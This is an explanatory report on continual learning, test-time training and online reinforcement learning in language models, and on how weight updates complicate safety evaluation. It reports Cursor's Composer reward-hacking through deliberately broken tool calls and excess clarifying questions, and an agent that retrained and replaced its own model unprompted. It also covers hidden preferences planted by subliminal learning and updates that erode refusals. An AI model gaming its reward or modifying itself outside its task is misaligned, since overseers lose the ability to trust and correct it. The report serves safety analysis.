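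The researchers trained Hope from scratch at 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger model averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a Transformer. Hope was worse than the Transformer at exact recall. The Transformer found a long random identifier in 16,000 tokens 40.8% of the time, compared with 24.8% for Hope and 21.2% for Titans. In the same series of tests, Titans found a hidden number 75.4% of the time, well below the best figure in the Titans paper, though the models and training differed.

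The team also converted Meta's Llama 3 models with three billion and eight billion weights by putting their feed-forward blocks on different schedules and continuing pre-training for 15 billion tokens. On three datasets that require a model to learn new categories of text in stages, the converted models were more accurate than the same Llama models learning only from examples in the context window.

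In another test, models studied two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other and then translated phrases from both into English. A model using ordinary in-context learning did almost as badly as if it had never seen the study material. Hope with three extra levels of memory scored nearly as well as ordinary in-context learning did when each language was studied alone. The two-number example showed the same kind of forgetting on a smaller scale, and here memory levels that update at different speeds reduced it considerably.

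Hope also kept a good score on a reasoning test with ten million tokens of context, while large models such as GPT-4 failed beyond about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The comparison favours Hope because the team fine-tuned it, but not the large models, on the benchmark. According to the paper, small models, including Hope, can do much worse without this fine-tuning.

### Training on the next token while reading

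The memories in TTT layers, Titans and Hope learn to match keys with values, which helps only indirectly with predicting text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) drops the keys and values from the inner loop. Its model, TTT-E2E, predicts each next token of the document and trains on the error, so the inner loop uses the same objective as pre-training.

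The network is a standard Transformer whose attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens, so anything earlier has to be stored in the weights. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, the system takes one gradient step on the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. In the version with 760 million weights, the layers that change hold 88 million, or about 12%.

These layers can also hold knowledge from pre-training, so an update could damage that knowledge as well as the memory of the current document. To preserve older knowledge, each updated block has a second feed-forward layer that never changes. This fixed layer can limit what the model forgets, but it cannot keep the model's behaviour constant, because the network computes with both layers together.

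Conventional pre-training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates, whereas the outer loop in TTT-E2E trains starting weights to predict well after they have been updated. In a small network without attention, updating conventionally trained weights barely improved on having no memory, while updating weights trained by the outer loop did almost as well as full attention.

The model takes its first gradient step only after reading a block of about 1,000 tokens, so a test made up of short harmful requests with short answers would run entirely on the starting weights, even with the update mechanism switched on. A user who first supplies a document of 128,000 tokens would get answers from weights updated roughly 128 times. Testing with long inputs would exercise the updates, though only for the documents in the test.

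TTT-E2E also trains on text it generates. Each time it has written enough to fill a block, it takes a gradient step on that block and continues with the new weights. To check that this did no harm, the researchers had the model continue book passages for about 8,000 tokens and used another language model to score how natural the text was. TTT-E2E scored better than full attention, and the researchers read about 20 samples and found them reasonable. They describe this evaluation as limited. The models had pre-training and long-text training but no instruction tuning, so the experiments provide no evidence about refusals.

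Tandon and colleagues trained models at five sizes from 125 million to three billion weights and compared them with six alternatives, including Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and a Transformer with full attention. At three billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention and kept that advantage as contexts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while the other efficient designs fell behind. It processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast as full attention, but training was 3.4 times slower at the short context length where most pre-training takes place.

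Better prediction did not bring better recall. These are success rates for finding a hidden item in the three-billion-weight models:

| Design | Number, 16,000 tokens | Number, 128,000 tokens | Identifier, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 86% | 64% |
| Limited attention, no memory | 43% | 5% | 5% |
| TTT layers with keys and values | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| TTT-E2E | 43% | 5% | 3% |

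Neither kind of memory did better than a model with the same attention window and no memory. The models evidently found an item when it lay within the window and almost never otherwise. Tandon and colleagues explain that compression discards details that seem irrelevant, such as a random number in a novel.

The table is also relevant to the claims for Titans. The TTT layers in this comparison train on keys and values, and Tandon and colleagues say that Titans and Nested Learning are built similarly. The 43% here is far below the 97.4% in the Titans paper for a similar task at the same length. Tandon and colleagues did not test Titans itself, and its momentum and forgetting gate may account for some of the difference. A direct replication at this scale would be more informative than either figure.

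### Later designs

Researchers have since adapted fast weights to models that were not built for them. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses an existing part of a pre-trained Transformer's feed-forward layers as the fast weights. After continued pre-training prepares the network for the updates, the system trains these weights to predict the model's own internal representation of the next position. Tandon and colleagues had suggested starting from a finished Transformer to reduce the cost of training. If the approach works at scale, a developer could add an inner loop to an existing model.

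Other work applies the method beyond text. *RoboTTT* (2026) puts fast weights into robot control policies, which need to account for a long history of observations. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) uses them in a vision model that predicts how a scene would look from new viewpoints. The model also keeps a stable set of anchor weights, estimates which fast weights matter most, and pulls those back towards their anchors to limit drift. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) treats its memory as a restricted form of the same method, with one gradient step per token.

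### What resets, and when

All four main designs can return to known weights, but they differ in what changes and in what marks the end of a session.

| Design | What changes during reading | How often | When the change ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | A small network inside each layer | Every 16 tokens | Each new sequence starts again from W₀ |
| Titans | A separate memory network | Every token | When the context ends |
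| Hope | Memories that compute keys, values and step sizes, plus a chain of feed-forward blocks | Each block on its own schedule | When the context ends; in one version, faster blocks also reset during reading |
| TTT-E2E | Feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network | About every 1,000 tokens | At the end of the document |

The entry for Titans is based on a general statement in *Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues. The paper classes test-time training and memorisation as forms of in-context learning, in which the acquired knowledge "does not persist once the current context is removed". By that measure, Titans' weight changes last no longer than text in a context window.

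The same paper describes three ways to connect Hope's feed-forward blocks. In the fully nested version, each block returns to its learned starting weights at the end of its own context. The other two versions also have learned starting weights, but their definitions include no schedule for returning to them, so whoever runs the system would have to choose one. The authors say they want a model with no clear boundary between training and use, which suggests that they regard the reset as a limitation.

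A forgetting gate cannot replace a reset. It shrinks the memory's weights towards zero rather than restoring their starting values, and how much it shrinks them depends on the text. Titans can learn to clear its memory when the subject changes, but it is not guaranteed to do so between one user's document and the next.

A longer session also allows more drift before the reset. At one update per 1,000 tokens, a model reading a context of ten million tokens would update its weights 10,000 times before they returned to their starting values. An agent that works on one project for weeks in a single context could go through more updates than a chatbot that never resets but holds only short conversations.

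The main experiments with TTT layers and TTT-E2E start every test sequence from the same weights, and Hope's translation test takes place within one context. None of these carries updates between sessions. Tandon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that comes closer, in which a robot's control system trained on a continuous video of its workspace. This training improved performance much more when the system was not reset after each prediction. Tandon and colleagues argue that real-world experience is more like one connected sequence than a set of separate questions, so what a system learned from the last problem often helps with the next.

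An operator could carry updates over with little extra engineering, by saving the final fast weights and loading them at the start of the next session. It is less certain that the model would still work well, because the outer loop in TTT-E2E prepared the starting weights for updates over at most 128,000 tokens. A memory that accumulated updates for months would reach weights that training had not prepared it for.

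## How do models learn from their users, and how far have laboratories gone?

An operator who carries updates from one session to the next needs a steady supply of training data, and a product's users provide it. They accept or reject suggestions, correct mistakes and give up on tasks. A persistent update turns those reactions into weight changes that later users receive too. The process is a loop:

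1. The product logs what the model produced and how the user reacted.
2. Software converts each reaction into a training signal.
3. A training job updates the weights.
4. The operator puts the updated model into service, and the logging continues.

A user's correction provides the most information, because the corrected version can be used directly as the training target. Whether the user accepts an output is only a yes or a no, so it works as a reward. An outcome, such as whether a piece of code is still in the project later, is better evidence that the output was useful, but takes longer to observe.

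RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of this loop for code completion, built on the open-source coding assistant Continue. The software records an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if ten seconds pass or the programmer types something else. If a programmer stops to answer the phone, the software may therefore record a good suggestion as rejected, so the training needs enough data to average out such errors.

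### Frequent versions and continuous updates

For testing, whether the loop has version boundaries matters more than how fast it runs. At a version boundary, the developer has a fixed set of weights that it can test before deciding whether to release them to users.

GitHub says in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* that it trains dozens of candidate models a month for one feature of its coding assistant. Although it trains this often, each candidate goes through three stages of testing before release: offline tests, use by GitHub's own staff, and an A/B test, which compares results between users given the new model and users given the old one.

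The boundary is weaker in RLinf, the open version of the loop. It sends each updated model straight back to the coding assistant to collect more feedback, and runs its A/B test after online training ends. The programmers who supply the feedback are therefore using weights that nobody has yet compared with the original.

The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes a research system from four American universities that also automates the decision to train. It updates the agent's LoRA weights during set sleeping hours, when the keyboard and mouse are idle, or when the user's calendar shows a meeting. The researchers tested the system on 44 simulated workdays, so its behaviour with real users is unknown.

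Weights can also change when nobody has set up a loop to update them. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports controlled experiments from September 2026 in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it, without being instructed to.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, keeps training its commercial Tab model on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the training method.

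In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Showing a suggestion with a 10% chance gives an average reward of −0.15. If the model shows such suggestions half the time, one update of the kind used in the ten-answer voting example, with a step size of 1, lowers that rate to about 48%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

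The update depends on how the current model's reward would change if its behaviour changed slightly, so it requires reactions to that model's suggestions, known as on-policy data. After each update, the old reactions describe a model that is no longer in use, so Cursor has to deploy the new one to collect more. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint (a snapshot of the weights) and gather the data for the next update, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day.

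The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the benefit came from showing fewer bad suggestions.

### Cursor Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for it. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions, using a set of tests that includes its own CursorBench, and deploys the checkpoint if the results are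 good.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release more than 30 checkpoints a week. Users receive them through Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. In the about ten weeks between Anthropic's last two releases, a five-hour cycle could produce more than 300 checkpoints.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. Training on real interactions avoids both problems.

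An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency, or waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two gains are modest, and Cursor does not report the number of users or a margin of error. But the gains come from programmers doing their own work, so they are better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score.

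Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing the task better. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Discarded examples earned no positive reward either, but penalising valid attempts at hard tasks makes other outputs more likely, which is probably how the broken calls spread. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

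The second fault was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Tab's reward also makes it safer to suggest nothing, which is what Cursor wants when a suggestion is likely to fail, but a user who asks an agent for a change wants it made. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

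Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to hide, because users trying to get work done will object. That may hold for broken tool calls, but a clarifying question often looks sensible, and reviewers who read a few conversations might have approved of every one. The problem was visible only in the rate of such questions across many conversations and over time, which a test of one checkpoint could easily miss.

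The tests before each rollout also have to fit within the cycle. If every checkpoint needed a week of outside evaluation, Cursor could make only one update in the time it can now make 30. Jackson and colleagues name only one test, CursorBench, so it is unclear whether any of the others check how a checkpoint responds to harmful requests.

Cursor also still releases named versions. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026), the company built Composer 2.5 from the open weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, using further pre-training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would need separate tests if each had its own weights.

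### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

When a user presses Tab, the system learns that the suggestion was good but not why, which is partly why Cursor needs so much data for each update. A page of documentation or a user's explanation contains far more information. Training directly on such text works poorly, even though it is the obvious way to learn from it.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested an alternative called SEAL in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model rewrites the text into training data, called a self-edit, and then trains on it. For a passage about a bridge that replaced a ferry in 1932, the self-edit might include the statements "Before 1932, people crossed by ferry" and "The ferry is older than the bridge". Training on the same fact in several forms makes the model more likely to recall it when a question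 uses different words from the passage.

SEAL has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop is a short fine-tuning run with LoRA:

θ' = SFT(θ, SE)

Here SE is the self-edit and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. The model with weights θ' then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop uses its score to teach the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits, and the team tested each in three separate training runs, for 750 runs in all. The team then fine-tuned the model on the best self-edit for each passage. One round took about six hours on two high-end processors, and the team ran two rounds.

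The team tested SEAL on 974 questions about 200 new passages, using a model with seven billion weights. In the first column of results, the model studied one passage at a time. In the second, it studied all 200 in a single training run.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own rewriting, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
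| Passage and rewriting by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage barely helped. A service that trained directly on its chat logs might therefore change its weights a great deal but remember few of the facts in those logs. Rewriting the passage helped much more, accounting for most of the improvement in the 200-passage test, where the outer loop added only 2.8 points. SEAL's 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column is too small to mean much, though it is notable that a seven-billion-weight model produced training data about as useful as GPT-4.1's.

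In a second experiment, SEAL chose the transformations, step size and number of passes through the data for its own test-time training on ARC puzzles. With these settings, 72.5% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 20% before the outer loop and none without test-time training. The test used only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the team had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings designed by people, which scored 100%. The result shows that the model can learn to configure its own training, but gives little indication of how well it would do on ordinary puzzles.

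In the earlier notation, θ' = T(θ, D; λ), the model generates D and sometimes sets part of λ. An evaluator who has the starting weights and the passage doesn't know what the model will train on, because the self-edit depends partly on chance. After a persistent update, the model generates the next self-edit with its changed weights.

Most of these experiments tested updates one at a time. When the team applied self-edits in sequence, each on a new passage, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages. It did not collapse, but SEAL had no mechanism to protect old knowledge. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that measures each proposed edit, then accepts it, scales it down or rejects it. The gate can prevent only the damage that its measurements detect.

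SEAL also takes a lot of compute to train, because each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate during the outer loop. The method depends on questions with known answers, which conversations with users don't provide. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions. That would make the method easier to use on ordinary text, but training might then reward the model for learning its own misunderstandings.

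### Self-distillation: learning with less forgetting

Much of the damage in fine-tuning comes from training a model to imitate text it would not have written. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which reduces this damage by having the model learn from its own answers. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher reads the question and an expert's example answer, while the student reads only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

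The team shows that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

r = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the student's probability of giving answer y to question x, and π(y | x, c) is the teacher's probability after it has also read the example c. In the earlier case of the software library that renamed a function, the student might use the old name 80% of the time and the new name 20%. After reading a correct example, the teacher might use the old name 30% of the time and the new one 70%. With natural logarithms, the reward is log(0.3/0.8) = −0.98 for the old name and log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 for the new one. Once the student also reaches 30% and 70%, both rewards are zero and no longer push it to change. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning would keep pushing the student towards the exact wording of the example.

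In practice, the team got better results from a related loss that compares the two sets of probabilities in the other direction. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher's probabilities shift during training.

The method works only if the teacher gives good answers while staying close to the original model. In one test, the original model chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without examples and for all of them with examples. The team also measured how far outputs moved from the original model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

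To test whether SDFT could add new facts, the researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the new facts without naming the events.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
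| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Reading the right article while answering | 91% | 100% |

As in the SEAL experiments, training on the raw text taught the model very little. Training with SDFT made it nearly as accurate as a model given the right article in its prompt.

In another experiment, one model learned three skills in turn: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. Each skill deteriorated under ordinary fine-tuning once training moved to the next, but with SDFT the model kept earlier skills while learning new ones. After SDFT training on a single skill, the model's scores also held up on six general benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, following instructions and programming, although the team acknowledges that some forgetting remains. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model still refuses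 harmful requests, so the results are not evidence that SDFT preserves refusals.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a three-billion-weight model, which was too weak to learn much from the examples, but it was four points better at seven billion weights and seven points better at 14 billion. The student also picked up unintended habits from the teacher, and sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. The team suppressed this by ignoring the first few words of each answer during training, which they describe as a heuristic fix.

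The method also depends on someone supplying good examples. The researchers leave learning from user conversations to future work, so SDFT is not yet a way to run Cursor's kind of loop on a general-purpose chatbot. User conversations contain mistakes and deliberate attempts at manipulation, and a teacher model given a bad example will pass its flaws on to the model being trained.

### The predictions of 2025

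Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts how interest in continual learning grew quickly in 2025. In a June essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models and a major obstacle to general intelligence. He did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him in an interview several months later.

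Anthropic's staff were more optimistic. In August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Google's papers on Titans and Nested Learning added to the optimism. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, then predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Others doubted that the problem needed solving. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that larger models with more context would produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that language models could transform society even without continual learning.

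### The record to December 2026

Many products remember things about their users by storing them outside the model's weights. Claude, for example, saves information from chats in a separate database, as Transformer explains, and telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

Some commercial services change weights for a customer. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers tune Gemini models with LoRA. But the customer has to request each training run, and ordinary conversations with Gemini don't start one.

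By December 2026, no laboratory had confirmed offering a general-purpose model whose weights change through user interactions without a new release. Anthropic continued to publish new versions of Claude with their own evaluations. Google's Titans and Hope are research models, and their published tests do not involve learning from a product's customers. In the MIT experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small model rather than its own, and the changes did not come from users. Cursor has gone furthest towards continuous learning from users, but its product is specialised for coding, and it runs a test before each new Composer checkpoint.

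Developers disclose so little that a laboratory could be running such a system without saying so. But a model that seems to remember past conversations would not be evidence of this, because those conversations could be stored in a database.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which appeared in the same month as SDFT, reported a better balance between learning and forgetting than a standard reinforcement-learning method. By July, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) had examined the limits of self-distillation, and in November *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposed another approach to continual learning.

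The November preprint on models that edit their own weights also fell far short of a finished solution. The Rio Times reports that three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The preprint calls for a person to approve every model produced this way, which would restore a boundary between versions.

Douglas's prediction had not come true by December 2026, at least if a satisfying solution means a general-purpose product that learns from use and keeps what it already knew. His wording is loose enough that someone who counts databases and notes as continual learning could judge the prediction more favourably. Methods for reducing forgetting improved in 2026, but they worked on chosen examples and in tests lasting a few tasks, while a public chatbot would have to learn from millions of people for months.

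## Does it matter whether learning is stored in weights, context or notes?

A sceptic could object that weight updates add nothing new, because a model with frozen weights already behaves differently after a long conversation or when given saved notes. On this view, running the untested weights θ₁₀₀₀ is no worse than having an untested conversation with the tested weights θ₀.

Models with frozen weights change a great deal through context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts arguing for the opposing position. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that context alone can weaken a model's refusals.

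### Fast weights as a form of attention

The objection also has a mathematical basis. The simplest fast-weight memory is a grid of numbers, W, that starts at zero. For each token with key k and value v, it adds the grid v kᵀ, whose entries are the products of each number in v with each number in k. After many tokens,

W = Σ v kᵀ

To read the memory, the system multiplies W by a query q:

Wq = Σ v (k·q)

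The right-hand side is a kind of attention, in which each value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that a Transformer's attention takes this form when you remove the softmax, the step that turns the matches into positive shares that add up to one. Researchers call this form linear attention.

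The two facts from the earlier two-number memory show that the formulas agree. The first has key (1, 0) and value 2, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 1. Stored as weights, they add up to 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), and the query (1, 0) returns 2.6. If they are kept as a list instead, their keys match the same query with scores of 1 and 0.6, and attention returns 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6. Nobody could tell from the answers whether the system had kept a list or changed its weights.

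*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to memories with several layers and momentum. The team simplified one such language model in stages until only linear attention remained, and its perplexity rose only from 16.43 to 16.80. They also retrained the model with every memory update reversed, so that each step increased the recall error. Perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the original. If the layer worked by storing and recalling values, this change should have ruined it. They conclude that these layers mix information much as attention does, which contradicts the usual description of them as memories.

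The proof covers layers that learn to match keys with values and whose memory ends in a simple linear step. Liu and colleagues expect it to apply to Titans but have not tested that. The proof does not cover test-time training with LoRA or TTT-E2E, whose inner loop uses no keys and values. The sceptic is largely right about the layers it does cover. If their fast weights reset at the end of a document, those weights act as compressed context.

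### Why the equivalence does not settle the question

Conversely, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prompt has the same effect as a temporary change to the weights of the feed-forward layer that follows attention. Suppose that layer has the weights (3, 2). For one token, attention passes the layer (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it, so the prompt raises the output from 3 to 5. Without the prompt, changing the weights to (5, 2) would also give 5.

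For a second token, attention passes (0, 1) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it, so the prompt raises the output from 2 to 5. Without the prompt, the weights (5, 2) would leave this token's output at 2, and raising it to 5 would take the weights (3, 5). A prompt therefore corresponds to a different weight change for each token, and the model stores none of these changes. A persistent update makes one change that applies to every token in every later conversation.

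Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, present a more general identity, which dates back to the 1960s. Any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as its starting weights plus attention over all its training examples:

Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ(xₜ·x)

Here xₜ is the layer's input at training step t, and eₜ is the error signal multiplied by the step size. In the single-weight example, training started from a weight of 0.5 and took one step on the input 2, with e = 0.4. For a new input of 1, the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × (2 × 1) = 1.3, the same output as the trained weight gives.

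This equivalence to attention also holds for persistent updates and pre-training. If it were enough to make an update count as context, all of pre-training would count as context, and a safety test of an untrained network would be as good as a test of the finished model. The objection therefore has to depend on practical matters, such as how long a change lasts and whether anyone can inspect or remove it.

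### Learning the same data in two ways

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that, overall, large models applied the same information more flexibly when it was in a prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it, though with some exceptions. Putting training data in a prompt therefore may not show an evaluator how a model would behave after training on it.

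*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with exact grammar rules. Fine-tuning did better on new strings of the kind the model had learned from, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. Both favoured similar generalisations, but the similarity declined as the models learned the language better from more examples. A model's behaviour when given data in a prompt is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of updating its weights on the same data, and may be a worse guide for a system that has learned a great deal.

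### Reading what the system has learned

A person or an automated filter can read a conversation or a notes file before the model uses it, but they can't read weights this way. For example, they can't tell from the weights alone whether the memory (2.6, 0.8) came from the two facts above or from a value of 2.6 stored under (1, 0) and a value of 0.8 stored under (0, 1).

An operator can keep the training data and read that instead, but the data may not show what the model learned from it. A model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than these numbers, then used LoRA to train a student model on 10,000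 of the remaining sequences.

The untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. In one version of the wolf experiment, the team trained the student with a system prompt, or standing instruction, that called it ChatGPT. After training, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when tested with its usual prompt. An auditor reading the training data would have seen only numbers, and an evaluator using the usual prompt would have missed the new preference.

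Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depends on the size of the LoRA addition, disappears when training adjusts all the weights, and did not appear in Llama 3.1. Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights, so this experiment gives little reason to expect the effect there. But a service that kept a small LoRA addition for each user would be using the kind of training that can produce it.

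Readable text can have hidden effects too. The conversations that shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs were in plain language, but no one could have told from reading them how large the shift would be. Some external stores also hold lists of numbers that people can't read. Text notes do have the advantage that a filter can check what the system has kept, whereas with weight updates it can check only the training material.

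### Removing one thing the system has learned

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez argues that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. He cites no experiment to support this, but the two-number memory illustrates the problem.

When that memory learned by correcting its errors, the first fact added (2, 0) and the second changed the total to (1.88, −0.16). Suppose the operator logged both updates and now wants to remove the first fact. Subtracting (2, 0) leaves (−0.12, −0.16), which returns −0.2 for the second key instead of 1. The second update corrected an error caused by the first, so it doesn't store the second fact on its own. To remove the first fact and keep the second, the operator has to return to the starting weights and train on the second fact alone, which gives (0.6, 0.8).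 Subtraction does work in the simpler memory that only adds, because (2.6, 0.8) − (2, 0) is also (0.6, 0.8).

Ordinary gradient training behaves like the error-correcting memory, because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. An operator could keep a full log and retrain without the unwanted example, but after many updates retraining would take a lot of compute. If the system learns from its users, the log would also contain their reactions to outputs that the unwanted example had influenced.

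Undoing everything is much easier. The operator can restore a saved copy of the weights or delete a LoRA addition, but this loses whatever the system has learned since. If users share the weights, removing one user's contribution this way also removes everyone else's later contributions. Deleting a note is more precise, though the agent may already have copied its content or written down conclusions based on it. The operator can at least search the agent's text for those traces.

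### Drift and copying

Notes can accumulate for years, but they affect a frozen model only through its context window. The service still runs θ₀ on a limited amount of text, and an evaluator who obtained that text could do the same. Persistent weight updates have no comparable limit unless the operator imposes one, so drift can keep growing.

Text is riskier in another respect, because agents can copy it more easily. An agent can pass a short notes file to any other agent that reads the same language, even one built on a different model, whereas a LoRA addition works only with the model it was made for. If the notes define an agent's goals or personality, copying them may recreate much of its behaviour elsewhere, without access to any weights. A harmful instruction in a notes file could therefore spread further than the same instruction stored in one user's private weights.

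A learning agent can be unsafe even if its weights stay frozen. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines agents' models, memories, tools and workflows for harmful changes, and describes the problem as pervasive.

### Comparing the storage places

The main options differ as follows:

| Where the change is | How long it lasts | Who is affected | Can people read it? | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
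| Context | Until the session ends | Usually one user | Yes | Yes, by removing text or ending the session |
| Notes | Until someone deletes them | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Yes, if they are text | Yes, one note at a time, though copies may remain |
| Fast weights that reset | Until the reset | Usually one user | No, but people can read the text that produced them | Yes, all at once |
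| Persistent weights for each user | Indefinitely | One user | No, and the training data may not show the effect | All at once, from a saved copy; no reliable way to remove one item |
| Persistent weights shared by all users | Indefinitely | Every user | No, and the training data may not show the effect | All at once, which also removes what other users contributed |

Most of the difference in risk comes from how long a change lasts, how widely it reaches and how easily it can be undone. On those measures, fast weights that reset are closer to context than to persistent weights. A permanent notes file that every user's agent reads could do more harm than weights that change during one person's session and then reset. An evaluator who asked only whether a system changes its weights would wrongly rank the temporary weight changes as the greater risk.

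Some of the difference between notes and shared persistent weights remains even when they match in duration, reach and permanence. They would match if a company kept one notes file that affected every user and never deleted anything from it. If the system starts giving dangerous answers, investigators can run the frozen model with parts of the file left out until they find the lines responsible. With updated weights, they can compare the model with earlier copies to find out when the behaviour changed, but they have no list of separate items to test.

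Weight updates can also damage safety training. Text in the context window can cause a frozen model to answer a request it should refuse, but the next session starts with the same weights. A persistent update changes those weights and can weaken refusals even if the training data has nothing to do with safety. Nothing in the next user's conversation would show that this had happened.

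## Do safety properties survive small weight updates?

In published experiments, weight updates damage a model's refusals anywhere from almost not at all to almost completely, depending mainly on the training data. In ordinary use, the update rule runs as designed on whatever a user happens to supply, but an attacker chooses the data to remove the refusals.

### Training on the request itself

Antonelli and colleagues tried test-time training on seven open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. In the mildest condition, the system trained the model to predict the words of the user's request, let it answer, and then restored the starting weights. All 50 requests were harmful, but the user did not interfere with the training.

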